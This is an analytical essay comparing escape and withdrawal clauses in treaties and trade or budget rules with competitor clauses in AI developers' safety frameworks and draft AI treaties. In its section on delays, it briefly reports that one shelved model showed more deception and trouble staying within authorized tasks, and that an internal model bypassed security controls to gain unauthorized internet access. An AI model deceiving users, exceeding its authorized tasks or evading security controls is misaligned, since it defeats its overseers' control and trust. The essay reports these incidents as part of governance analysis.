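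Another possible explanation is that a lapse in arms control is hard to reverse. Imports can resume once a government lifts a tariff, but a country that suspends a ban on nuclear weapons for two years may return to the treaty with a bomb and the knowledge to build more. Withdrawal doesn't prevent this either, but the other parties at least know that cooperation is over and can respond.

Both explanations fit the contrast between trade and arms control. Telling them apart requires cases where the pressure to escape is unpredictable and the harm is lasting, or where the same emergency threatens both reversible and irreversible harm.

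### North Korea and the nuclear treaty

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a country withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". The country must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what the events are. It judges for itself whether the events are serious enough, and the treaty sets no penalty for leaving.

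North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty in March 1993, after international inspectors asked to visit two sites where they suspected it was hiding nuclear waste. In June, during talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice, argued that only one day of the notice period remained, and declared itself out of the treaty the next day. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the United Nations doesn't recognize the withdrawal as legitimate.

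The notice period was supposed to give other countries time to react, but North Korea counted the days that had passed in 1993 toward its withdrawal ten years later. A clause can prevent this by restarting the period whenever a party revives its notice. The treaty also didn't say what a departing member must do with nuclear material acquired during its membership. North Korea had about 8,000 spent fuel rods from a reactor it had run as a member. It expelled the inspectors who were monitoring the rods and said it had extracted the plutonium.

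### Landmines and the war in Ukraine

The 1997 landmine convention has stricter exit terms. It bans anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances" and requires a withdrawing country to give six months' notice and a full explanation. If the country is at war when the six months end, its withdrawal takes effect only when the war is over.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal from the Ottawa Treaty in June 2025, followed by Finland in July and Poland in August. All five cited the threat from Russia, and none was at war. Poland's withdrawal, the last, took effect on February 20, 2026. The treaty still has 162 members, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

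Ukraine couldn't leave in the same way because it was already fighting. Instead, it announced that it had suspended the convention as of July 17, 2025. Under a draft law, the suspension would last until the war ended, as determined by criteria listed in the law. The foreign ministry argued that the convention put Ukraine in an unjust position by limiting its ability to defend itself (Petrenko, 2025, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*). Russia has never joined the convention and has used mines extensively.

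The landmine convention doesn't mention suspension, so Ukraine invoked Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which permits withdrawal or suspension after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Ukraine says that when it joined the landmine convention, it relied on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States committed not to use force against it. It argues that Russia's invasion removed an essential basis of its consent to the landmine convention.

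Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) replies that any country joining a weapons treaty could have foreseen fighting a war, even if not this one. It adds that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention excludes the outbreak of war between states from the rule on changed circumstances. If so, Ukraine couldn't use the rule it relied on, but that wouldn't by itself show that suspension is forbidden.

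The international lawyer Robert Kolb is more open to Ukraine's argument in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He notes that Article 62 excludes changes the parties actually foresaw, not every change they could have foreseen. But no international tribunal has accepted a claim of changed circumstances since the Vienna Convention came into force, and a country that makes one must follow a procedure involving the other parties. Kolb also considers whether a state with a right to withdraw may suspend instead, on the maxim that whoever can do more can do less. Such a suspension would have to meet the conditions for withdrawal, so it couldn't begin until the war ended. He concludes that Ukraine remains bound, with some doubt about Article 62. That seems right, since the drafters delayed wartime withdrawals and so almost certainly foresaw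 war.

At a meeting in December 2025, Ukraine's fellow members of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation", according to its *22MSP Final Report* (2025). Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia had formally objected to Ukraine's notice of suspension. The meeting imposed no penalty and invited Ukraine to a "cooperative dialogue".

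The case suggests that domestic uncertainty does not fully explain the lack of escape clauses. The pressure on Ukraine was sudden and extreme, but it came from abroad. By Rosendorff and Milner's logic, a treaty exposed to such shocks should benefit from an escape clause, yet the drafters allowed none. One plausible reason is that mines go on killing for decades. Almost a quarter of Ukraine may already be contaminated by mines and other unexploded ordnance.

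Another, simpler reason is that the convention exists largely to protect civilians in wartime. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* warns that accepting Ukraine's suspension would have let countries set aside their duties when civilians needed them most. A promise to hold back dangerous AI models has a similar problem if it lapses whenever competition intensifies, because that is when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

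However, the ban on wartime exit gives nervous members a reason to leave early, because a country that fears invasion has to withdraw at least six months before it happens. The five countries that left are all neighbors of Russia. They may never fight it, but the treaty already no longer binds them. Kolb adds that fear of being trapped may discourage other countries from joining such treaties. If an AI agreement forbade exit during a race, cautious members might likewise leave at the first sign of one.

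### Suspending human rights

Human rights treaties allow temporary suspension, which lawyers call derogation. Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government may suspend certain rights during an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", but only as far as the emergency strictly requires. It must tell the UN secretary-general which rights it has suspended, why, and when the suspension will end. Other members can then challenge the suspension before the UN Human Rights Committee.

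The drafters saw this clause partly as a restraint. Britain argued in 1947 that wars loosened treaty obligations unless a treaty provided otherwise, so an express clause would keep governments from suspending rights arbitrarily.

Some rights can never be suspended, including the right to life and freedom from torture and slavery. An insurrection can create pressure both to impose a curfew and to torture prisoners, yet the treaty permits only the curfew, which helps to separate the two explanations for escape clauses. Part of the reason is reversibility, since a government can lift a curfew but can't undo a death. But the conventions on race and sex discrimination also forbid derogation, even though governments can end discriminatory laws. The drafters were protecting rights they considered fundamental as well as preventing permanent harm.

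Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011), in *Emergency and Escape*, examined who uses these clauses in the covenant and in the European and American human rights conventions. They identified 1,193 cases between 1977 and 2007 in which a member country was under a state of emergency for all or part of a year. Governments derogated in only about 20% of them. Stable democracies were more likely to derogate than other countries, as were countries whose courts could review the executive's decisions. Stable democracies with such courts were the most likely to derogate.

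Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that a derogation gives a government time with its own voters and judges by showing that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. A government that nobody at home can hold to account has little need for this and can violate the treaty instead. In support, they find that stable democracies are more likely to state which rights they are suspending and for how long. Trade with and aid from the United States and the European Union, by contrast, have no detectable effect on whether a country derogates.

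The evidence is weaker on whether derogations are temporary. Peru filed 264 of the 586 derogations in the data, partly because its constitution limits a state of emergency to sixty days but allows extensions. Israel has had one in force since 1991. Stable democracies and countries with strong courts tend to end theirs quickly, but only when political violence is low. The measure of court strength also covers only whether a court has the right powers, not whether it uses them.

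Later evidence is mixed too. *Pandemic Pass?* reports that derogations during COVID-19 did not follow the earlier pattern of democracies derogating most. Guatemala filed 18 derogations and Peru filed 17. *Do governments mean business when they derogate?* (Neumayer 2013) tests whether governments also violate the rights they aren't allowed to suspend. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite earlier work by Neumayer finding that autocracies step up violations of most covenant rights during emergencies.

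If this theory is right, a duty to disclose works mainly on parties that are already accountable to others. An AI developer with watchful employees and customers might openly invoke an escape clause to reassure them. A developer without such scrutiny would gain little from invoking the clause and could quietly ignore its promise.

### The EU's escape clause for defense

The European Union's budget rules set a path for each country's public spending and allow temporary departures from it, but keep some constraints in place. Under the national escape clause, a country can ask to exceed its path when exceptional circumstances outside its control have a major impact on its finances. The European Commission assesses the request, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, decides and sets a time limit. The extra spending must not endanger the sustainability of the country's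 debt over the medium term.

In March 2025 the Commission invited all 27 EU members to use the clause for defense and proposed a limit of 1.5% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2028. The Council approved its use by fifteen countries in July and by Germany in October, bringing the total to sixteen.

The extra debt remains after the clause expires, but the cap limits its size. A country with a GDP of €500 billion could exceed its path by €7.5 billion a year. If it used the full allowance, it would add about €30 billion of debt, or 6% of GDP, before interest. An agreement can therefore tolerate some irreversible harm if the harm is measurable and no single unit of it is catastrophic. Such a cap would be much less useful for published AI models, because releasing even one could do unlimited damage.

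France, Italy and Spain were not among the sixteen, probably in part because permission to borrow doesn't make borrowing cheaper. Countries that use the clause must pay lenders interest on the extra debt, so the EU doesn't have to set a charge for using it. The approval process is less demanding than it looks, because the Commission encouraged countries to apply and the ministers who judged the requests came from governments that might want the same relief. Countries are unlikely to need less defense in 2029, so they may press for an extension or a rule change when the four years end.

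### What a lapse leaves behind in AI

AI commitments differ in how far a party can undo a lapse. The table covers a hypothetical case in which a developer suspends one of four obligations for ninety days.

| Suspended obligation | What remains when the obligation binds again |
|---|---|
| Publishing a quarterly risk report | A gap that the developer can fill later |
| Testing a model before releasing it to users | Whatever users did with the model or learned from it |
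| Staying below a limit on training | A more capable model, which the developer could delete |
| Keeping a model's weights secret | Copies that nobody can recall |

A suspension of the training limit resembles the nuclear case most closely. The developer could promise to delete the new model when the suspension ends, but a model is a set of files, and outsiders would struggle to confirm that no copy survived. A suspension clause for the training limit might work if an outside body held the model from the start.

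### Leaving a treaty on advanced AI

Draft treaties on AI have borrowed from arms control, including its preference for withdrawal. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Under the current limits in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would prohibit any training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would cover computing clusters with the power of sixteen or more Nvidia H100 chips.

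A country could leave the treaty after twelve months' notice. During that time, it would have to hand over or permanently disable its covered clusters and its equipment for making AI chips. The draft's first article obliges the remaining members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent countries outside the treaty, including any that have left, from building superintelligence. MIRI also considers placing clusters in third countries or fitting them with switches that other members could use to shut them down.

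These terms close the gap that North Korea exploited, but they make leaving openly so unattractive that a determined country may prefer to cheat. It could keep its chips and declare that it had left. The duty to surrender them is therefore only as strong as the other members' ability to enforce it. This is the main argument for shutdown switches or for keeping the chips abroad, since both would work without the departing country's help.

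Chip factories present a longer-lasting problem than chips, because an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a related draft, warns that a country might join, build up a chip supply chain as a member and then withdraw. It therefore proposes tighter limits on sales of chip-making equipment than on sales of chips.

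The withdrawal terms in MIRI's draft focus on this hardware and set no separate rule for trained models. Without large clusters, a country would find it hard to run a model for many users or to train a better one. But it could store the weights on ordinary drives and use them again once it obtained chips elsewhere. A fuller clause would require a departing member to list its most capable models and either delete them or place them under outside control, though hidden copies would remain a risk.

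Finke recommends a much shorter notice period of four months for a hypothetical treaty between NATO members and China that caps the computing power used in training. He is concerned that a country outside the treaty could acquire enough chips to catch up and start building a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, so members that gave notice when construction began could resume larger training runs before being overtaken. Four months is short for an international agreement, at the 28th percentile of a set of 86.

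Finke's notice period protects the departing country from outsiders, while MIRI's gives the remaining members time to disarm the departing country. A four-month period would leave little time to dismantle clusters and verify the result. A twelve-month period could keep members bound by the treaty while an outsider overtook them, unless the treaty could stop the outsider too, as MIRI intends. Because construction times may change, a treaty that follows Finke's reasoning should provide for regular review of its notice period.

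If a treaty says nothing about withdrawal, the Vienna Convention generally doesn't let a party leave without the others' consent, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Finke suggests that if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members, this could count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which is a ground for withdrawal under Article 62. But that article excludes changes the parties foresaw, and anyone negotiating an AI treaty today would surely foresee this one. Members that want a right to leave in that situation should therefore write it into the treaty.

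## The ways out written into company safety frameworks

Treaties on advanced AI exist only as drafts, so the escape clauses developers can use today are those in their own safety frameworks. Several frameworks contain a competitor clause, which makes a developer's obligations depend on what its rivals do.

Companies revise these documents often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI's clause comes from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and the terms from Google DeepMind and Meta date from February 2025. Those three companies may have changed their wording since. OpenAI is the most likely to have done so, because it was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

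### Anthropic's first two clauses

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 made one exception to its promise to pause, which let the company substantially loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The policy's example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

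This trigger is about as demanding as the one for suspending human rights, which requires an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Neither a rival's early release nor a failing funding round would have met it. The procedure was much weaker, because governments would have been consulted but could not have refused, and the clause had no time limit or minimum level of protection.

By 2025 the condition for using an escape clause was far easier to meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without protections that keep the risk acceptable. A footnote let Anthropic lower those protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would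 then add little to the danger.

In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The admission is a real escape cost, but the lobbying is a doubtful one. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long advocated rules on risk assessment, so it would be promising to do more of what it already wants to do.

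Outsiders can't watch for the misuse of a clause they don't know about, and even Anthropic's own summary later left the footnote out. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the company's previous commitment as having applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

### What Anthropic now promises about competitors

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company no longer promises to reach an acceptable level of risk on its own. For each capability threshold, it lists what it plans to do whatever others do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. It won't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. Appendix A adds commitments for three situations:

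- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make that argument. It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
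- **A competitor has a better protection.** Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's commitment to delay reverses the usual burden of proof in an escape clause. A government that wants to suspend a tariff cut has to prove that it needs relief, and remains bound if it can't. Anthropic has to delay only if the evidence about its rivals is clear or strong, so it isn't bound to delay when the evidence is uncertain.

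Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model. A rival will probably have an equivalent within four months, and the rival's protections look weak. Anthropic lacks clear evidence that it leads and can't show that all its competitors are safe, so neither commitment to delay applies. Yet a developer is under the most pressure to cut corners in this situation.

The second commitment might not take effect even if the industry were careful. If Anthropic were 90% sure about each of five rivals, and its doubts about them were independent, it would be only 59% sure about all five. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgment. It also says it remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so, but this is only a statement of intent.

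Under Appendix A, when Anthropic is in the lead, its duty to delay lasts only until it stops believing that the lead is significant. A three-month delay could use up that lead. The duty would then end even if Anthropic still had no strong argument that its model was safe.

### When a model counts as highly capable

Both commitments to delay depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic applies to a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also does so if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with AI doing the research, and in a way that seems likely to speed up progress further.

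By "doubling the pace", Anthropic means fitting two years of progress into one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.

The July 2026 revision clarified that steady or slowing progress doesn't meet the definition, even if AI tools have made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. For instance, progress without AI might have fallen to half its old pace while AI brought it back to normal. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and such progress need not lead to that. The reason is sensible, but each revision of the definition also changes when the commitments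 in Appendix A apply.

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The next day, it said in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

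Anthropic can meet the threshold without having any model it calls highly capable. Appendix A also covers models that the company will "imminently" develop, so the duties of a leader may soon apply, but only if Anthropic also finds clear evidence that nobody else is near. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

METR, an outside evaluator, had already tried to check how close Anthropic was to the threshold. It examined the models that existed on July 15, with access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and much other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times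 from the private figures, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it.

When the result is this close, the answer depends heavily on who makes the judgment. Anthropic also controlled what METR could publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose the redactions and describe many of them in general terms. These descriptions are similar to the public summary that trade investigators can request from a company with confidential information. Readers learn that qualified people examined the evidence and what they concluded, but can't repeat the analysis.

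### Going ahead because others are dangerous too

The closest thing to an escape procedure in Anthropic's current policy is its rule on marginal risk analysis, the argument that a developer's own systems add relatively little to the danger other AI systems pose anyway. The rule applies when Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on this argument to justify going ahead.

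Anthropic must then explain how its models and protections compare with those of its competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, and what benefits it expects from continuing. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, must explicitly approve the risk report. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy need to approve it.

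These requirements make the argument harder to use casually. But a developer can avoid the extra approval by concluding that the risk is low in absolute terms, or that the comparison with rivals played only a minor role. The rule therefore gives developers an incentive to be optimistic about risk, much as the old policy did. The board and the trust receive every report after its approval, so they would have a chance to notice such optimism.

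Outside reviewers have a smaller role. They can criticize the decision in public but can't block it. Anthropic must use at least one when a report covers highly capable models and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review at other times, and it approves the choice of reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic can send them the report up to a week after sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days, so the review may arrive after the decision.

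Unlike any of Anthropic's earlier clauses, the policy keeps a minimum level of protection. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections, including automated filters on dangerous requests and security controls against theft. This minimum applies regardless of what competitors do, but Anthropic set it for the dangers of current models, and it would do little to contain a system capable of automating AI research.

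Anthropic can also depart from the protections it describes in a risk report. It promises either to keep to the description or to track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. It says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk, but it explicitly distinguishes these from temporary changes, which that promise doesn't cover.

Anthropic can temporarily deviate from its framework without an emergency, advance notice or an end date. Its reports come out every three to six months and describe the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic relaxed a protection just after that date, almost seven months could pass before the change appeared in the next report, and a ninety-day deviation could be over long before then. By contrast, a government has to notify its trading partners before it starts a trade safeguard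 measure.

Some flexibility of this kind is unavoidable because software fails and engineers sometimes have to turn a filter off. A framework that distinguished a two-hour repair from a two-month relaxation of safeguards would allow for repairs while keeping long relaxations visible.

### OpenAI's conditions for relaxing its protections

OpenAI's clause allows it to lower the protections it requires in an area of dangerous capability, such as biological weapons or hacking, if another developer builds or releases a system with high or critical capability in that area without comparable protections.

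The company promises to lower its own protections only after it has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this and judged that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its protections stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

OpenAI's clause is the most complete of the company clauses. Its trigger is an event that outsiders can at least partly observe when the rival has released its system to the public. An announcement also makes it harder to pass off use of the clause as ordinary compliance. However, OpenAI itself confirms the trigger and assesses the risk, and its leadership makes the final decision.

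The minimum it sets also allows a large drop in protection. If OpenAI's protections normally stop 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 20%, OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 30% and still be more protective. Under the trade rules, a government may go only as far as needed to remedy the injury. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to this limit is the test of overall risk, but the company could argue that a drop to 30% adds little risk because attackers would otherwise use the rival's model.

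That argument would sometimes be right, but it would be weaker if the rival's model were expensive, hard to obtain or worse at the dangerous task. It would also fail if the attackers already used OpenAI's products and were unlikely to switch. The most important of OpenAI's checks therefore depends on a forecast of how criminals will behave, which is hard for the company to make and harder for anyone else to verify.

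### Broader terms at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's February 2025 wording is less specific. The company reasoned that some protections lose much of their value to society if other developers don't adopt them. It therefore presented them as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures.

Google DeepMind's condition hardly counts as an escape clause, because it specifies neither a triggering event nor a procedure for using it. The company wouldn't have to announce that it was relying on the condition. It is also unclear how many other developers would have to fall short, or by how much. A trading partner offered such a term would probably treat the whole promise as provisional.

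Meta's framework from the same month had a similar effect without a separate clause. Its thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. Meta promised not to release a model that reached the high threshold and to stop developing one that reached the critical threshold. On a natural reading, if a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it and so would not cross either threshold.

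In the language of trade agreements, that term is an exception rather than an escape. Meta would not be suspending its commitment by using it, so it would have nothing to announce or later resume. Terms of this kind are the hardest to monitor because a release under one looks the same as ordinary compliance.

### The clauses compared

The table leaves out Meta because Meta's term has no procedure to compare. For Anthropic's current policy, it lists the escape as the absence of a duty to delay, together with the procedure for relying on marginal risk.

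| | Anthropic 1.0 (September 2023) | Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Rival passes a threshold without equivalent protections | No clear evidence of a lead, and no strong evidence that all close rivals are safe | Rival builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable protections | Others don't adopt similar measures |
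| Who decides | Anthropic, after consulting governments | Anthropic | Anthropic, including its board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| What it must publish | Its case, as far as possible | The overall level of risk | Its comparison with rivals and its reasoning, with redactions | The change, and support for its claim to be safer than the rival | Nothing specified |
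| Minimum protection | None stated | None stated | Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | More than the rival's | None stated |
| Escape cost | Consultation and publicity | Admission of risk, and lobbying for regulation | Extra approval and disclosure | Public admission | None |
| When the obligation returns | Not stated | Not stated | If Anthropic's evidence about rivals changes | Not stated | Not stated |

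None of these clauses sets an expiry date for the escape or requires an outside finding before the developer acts. AI developers face no equivalent of the US International Trade Commission, which could refuse. In the American steel case, the president could not protect fifteen industries because the commission found that they had not been injured.

None of them expressly requires the company to restore its original protections either, although two could bring back some protection. Anthropic's duty to delay could apply again if its evidence about rivals changed, but Anthropic has no deadline for checking that evidence. OpenAI has to keep its protections stronger than the rival's, so its minimum would rise if the rival improved. In the earlier example, if the rival went from stopping 20% of dangerous requests to stopping 60%, OpenAI would have to stop more than 60%, but it could still remain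 well below its original 99%.

The purpose of the clauses partly explains why they have no end dates. A trade safeguard measure relieves an industry that is suffering, so the government must prove serious injury. OpenAI doesn't have to show that a rival has taken any of its customers, because its justification is that its protections no longer achieve much, not that they have become too expensive. Anthropic's 2025 footnote had the same justification.

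This has the advantage that nobody has to verify how much commercial pressure the developer is under. It also means an end date would suit some cases better than others. If a rival has published a dangerous model's weights, the danger won't disappear after ninety days, and the developer should arguably amend its commitment openly. If the rival serves the model from its own computers, it could add protections within weeks. The reason for the escape would then be gone, but without a scheduled review the developer could keep using the escape clause indefinitely.

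The escape clauses all require little of the developer, mainly disclosure and approval. No clause makes the developer pay anyone, give up revenue or wait before using it again. Disclosure also deters less when the company decides what to redact.

### Delays that needed no escape clause

Developers sometimes hold back a model even when they could probably find a way to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

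OpenAI's competitor clause would probably not have helped it here. The clause covers protections in areas where a rival has released something dangerous, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its own conduct. The decision is good evidence that an internal standard can delay a major product while rivals keep releasing theirs. But OpenAI may have given up little, since a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

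Outsiders could confirm very little of this beyond the fact that OpenAI didn't release the model in October. They couldn't see the test results or the pass mark, or tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard or a lower one. Independent testers can study the newer model, but they can't compare it with the earlier one, which never left the company. An evaluator with access to both models and to OpenAI's written standard could have settled most of these questions.

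OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that September, after an internal model bypassed security controls and gained unauthorized internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei said no incident prompted Anthropic's training delay, which was announced in November. Anthropic judges its own progress on safety and security, and may extend the delay in January if it isn't satisfied. Outsiders also can't see when a training run starts, but the independent evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic might be able to confirm it.

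*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had started trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened after the six-week delay was announced. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster. A company that expects this kind of reaction has less reason to use an escape clause.

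Amodei also proposed that the law require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. It calls this an experiment, so it may accept a longer wait, but the difference gives a rough idea of how much restraint a leading developer will offer before its rivals have to do the same.

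## Clauses triggered by what competitors do

A developer can make its restraint depend on its rivals in two ways. It can promise to hold back unless a rival lapses, or to hold back only if it has proof that all its rivals comply. The two promises would be identical if everyone could see what everyone else was doing, but when the evidence is unclear, only the first still binds the developer. OpenAI's clause takes the first form, as did Anthropic's 2025 footnote. Anthropic's current commitments to delay are close to the second.

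The first form puts the burden of proof on the developer that wants to escape, as a trade safeguard does, while the second puts it on whoever wants the developer to stay bound. A careful rival has some reason to prove that it is careful, since that would keep the developer bound, but it may have to reveal secrets to do so. The first form also requires the developer to investigate its rivals before it can escape, while the second lets it stay free by not investigating.

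### How often each form fails

Suppose three developers have adopted the first form and all keep their word, but each has a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that a rival has lapsed. The chance that all three avoid this mistake in a given year is 0.95³, or about 86%, which leaves a 14% chance of at least one false trigger. Over five years, that chance rises to 54%.

Suppose a developer has adopted the second form and has four careful rivals. If it has an 80% chance of getting proof of compliance from each, it gets proof from all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The other 59% of the time, it is free to go ahead even though nobody has done anything wrong. For the promise to bind nine times out of ten, the chance of getting proof from each rival would have to be about 97%.

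Both calculations assume that a mistake or a missing proof at one company doesn't change the odds of one at another. This is probably not exactly true. Three developers may all believe the same false leak, and a better testing method would make every rival easier to check. If the errors always happened together, the chance of a false trigger would be only 5% a year, but all three developers would escape their commitments at once. If the proofs were always available or missing together, the chance of getting all four would rise to 80%.

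Small changes in wording have large effects. If the second form required proof from any three of the four rivals, it would bind 82% of the time instead of 41%, but one careless rival may be enough to cause a disaster. The first form could require each developer to have a second checker agree that a rival has lapsed. If that checker also erred 5% of the time, independently, the yearly chance of a false trigger would fall below 1%, though developers would miss more real lapses.

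The second form has a further weakness. If every developer adopts it and waits for proof that the others are holding back, they can all release dangerous models without breaking their promises. Some treaties have the same problem. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several, including the United States, still have not. The landmine convention needed only 40 ratifications, from any countries, and took effect within two years.

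The Second London Naval Treaty, which Britain, France and the United States signed in 1936, had a clause close to the first form. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons but let the parties exceed the limit if a country outside the treaty did. In early 1938 they suspected that Japan was building larger ships and asked it for assurances. Japan refused, and the three countries raised their limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was in fact secretly building battleships of more than 60,000 tons.

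The naval powers first presumed that Japan was within the limit, and moved the burden of proof to Japan only when it wouldn't answer a direct question. An AI clause could work the same way. The treaty's members also limited the escape by replacing one ceiling with another instead of dropping it. However, a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that spies can watch, while an AI developer might have only weeks to decide whether a rival's silence means anything.

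### How one escape leads to the next

Most of the damage from a false trigger comes from how rivals respond. Suppose developer A wrongly concludes that developer B has dropped its protections, and drops its own. B and C now see a real lapse, and their clauses let them drop theirs too. If they do, A's belief about B becomes true, and A can point to two rivals without protections. If each developer has to restore its protections only once its rivals comply, none has a duty to go first.

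The economist Maurice Obstfeld found a similar problem in currency policy. In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1997), he examines governments that promise to hold a fixed exchange rate but can devalue in an emergency if they accept a penalty. He shows that such a clause, which is meant to help a government through a crisis, can also cause one.

A simplified version of his model has one government in a slump, with output 3% below its target. Workers set their wages in advance. If they expect a devaluation, they ask for higher pay, which makes exports harder to sell. Each 1% of expected devaluation lowers output by another 1%, unless the government actually devalues. The government's loss is the square of the output gap plus the square of the devaluation, plus a fixed penalty, k, if it devalues.

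If nobody expects a devaluation, the government's loss from holding the rate is 3², or 9. Its best alternative is to devalue by 1.5%, which closes half the gap and gives a loss of 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, plus k. It therefore holds the rate if k is above 4.5. If everybody expects a devaluation of 3%, the gap grows to 6% and the loss from holding the rate is 36. Devaluing by 3% gives a loss of 3² + 3² = 18, plus k. If k is below 18, the government therefore devalues by exactly the amount people expected.

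When the penalty for devaluing is between 4.5 and 18, the government may hold the exchange rate or devalue, depending entirely on what people expect it to do. The slump is equally bad in both cases.

One country's escape can also put direct pressure on the next. Britain stopped defending the pound in September 1992, and the pound's fall made Irish goods more expensive in Britain, a major market for them. Ireland devalued by 10% the following January. Economists still disagree about how much of that crisis was self-fulfilling and how much came from high German interest rates, which would have strained the other currencies anyway.

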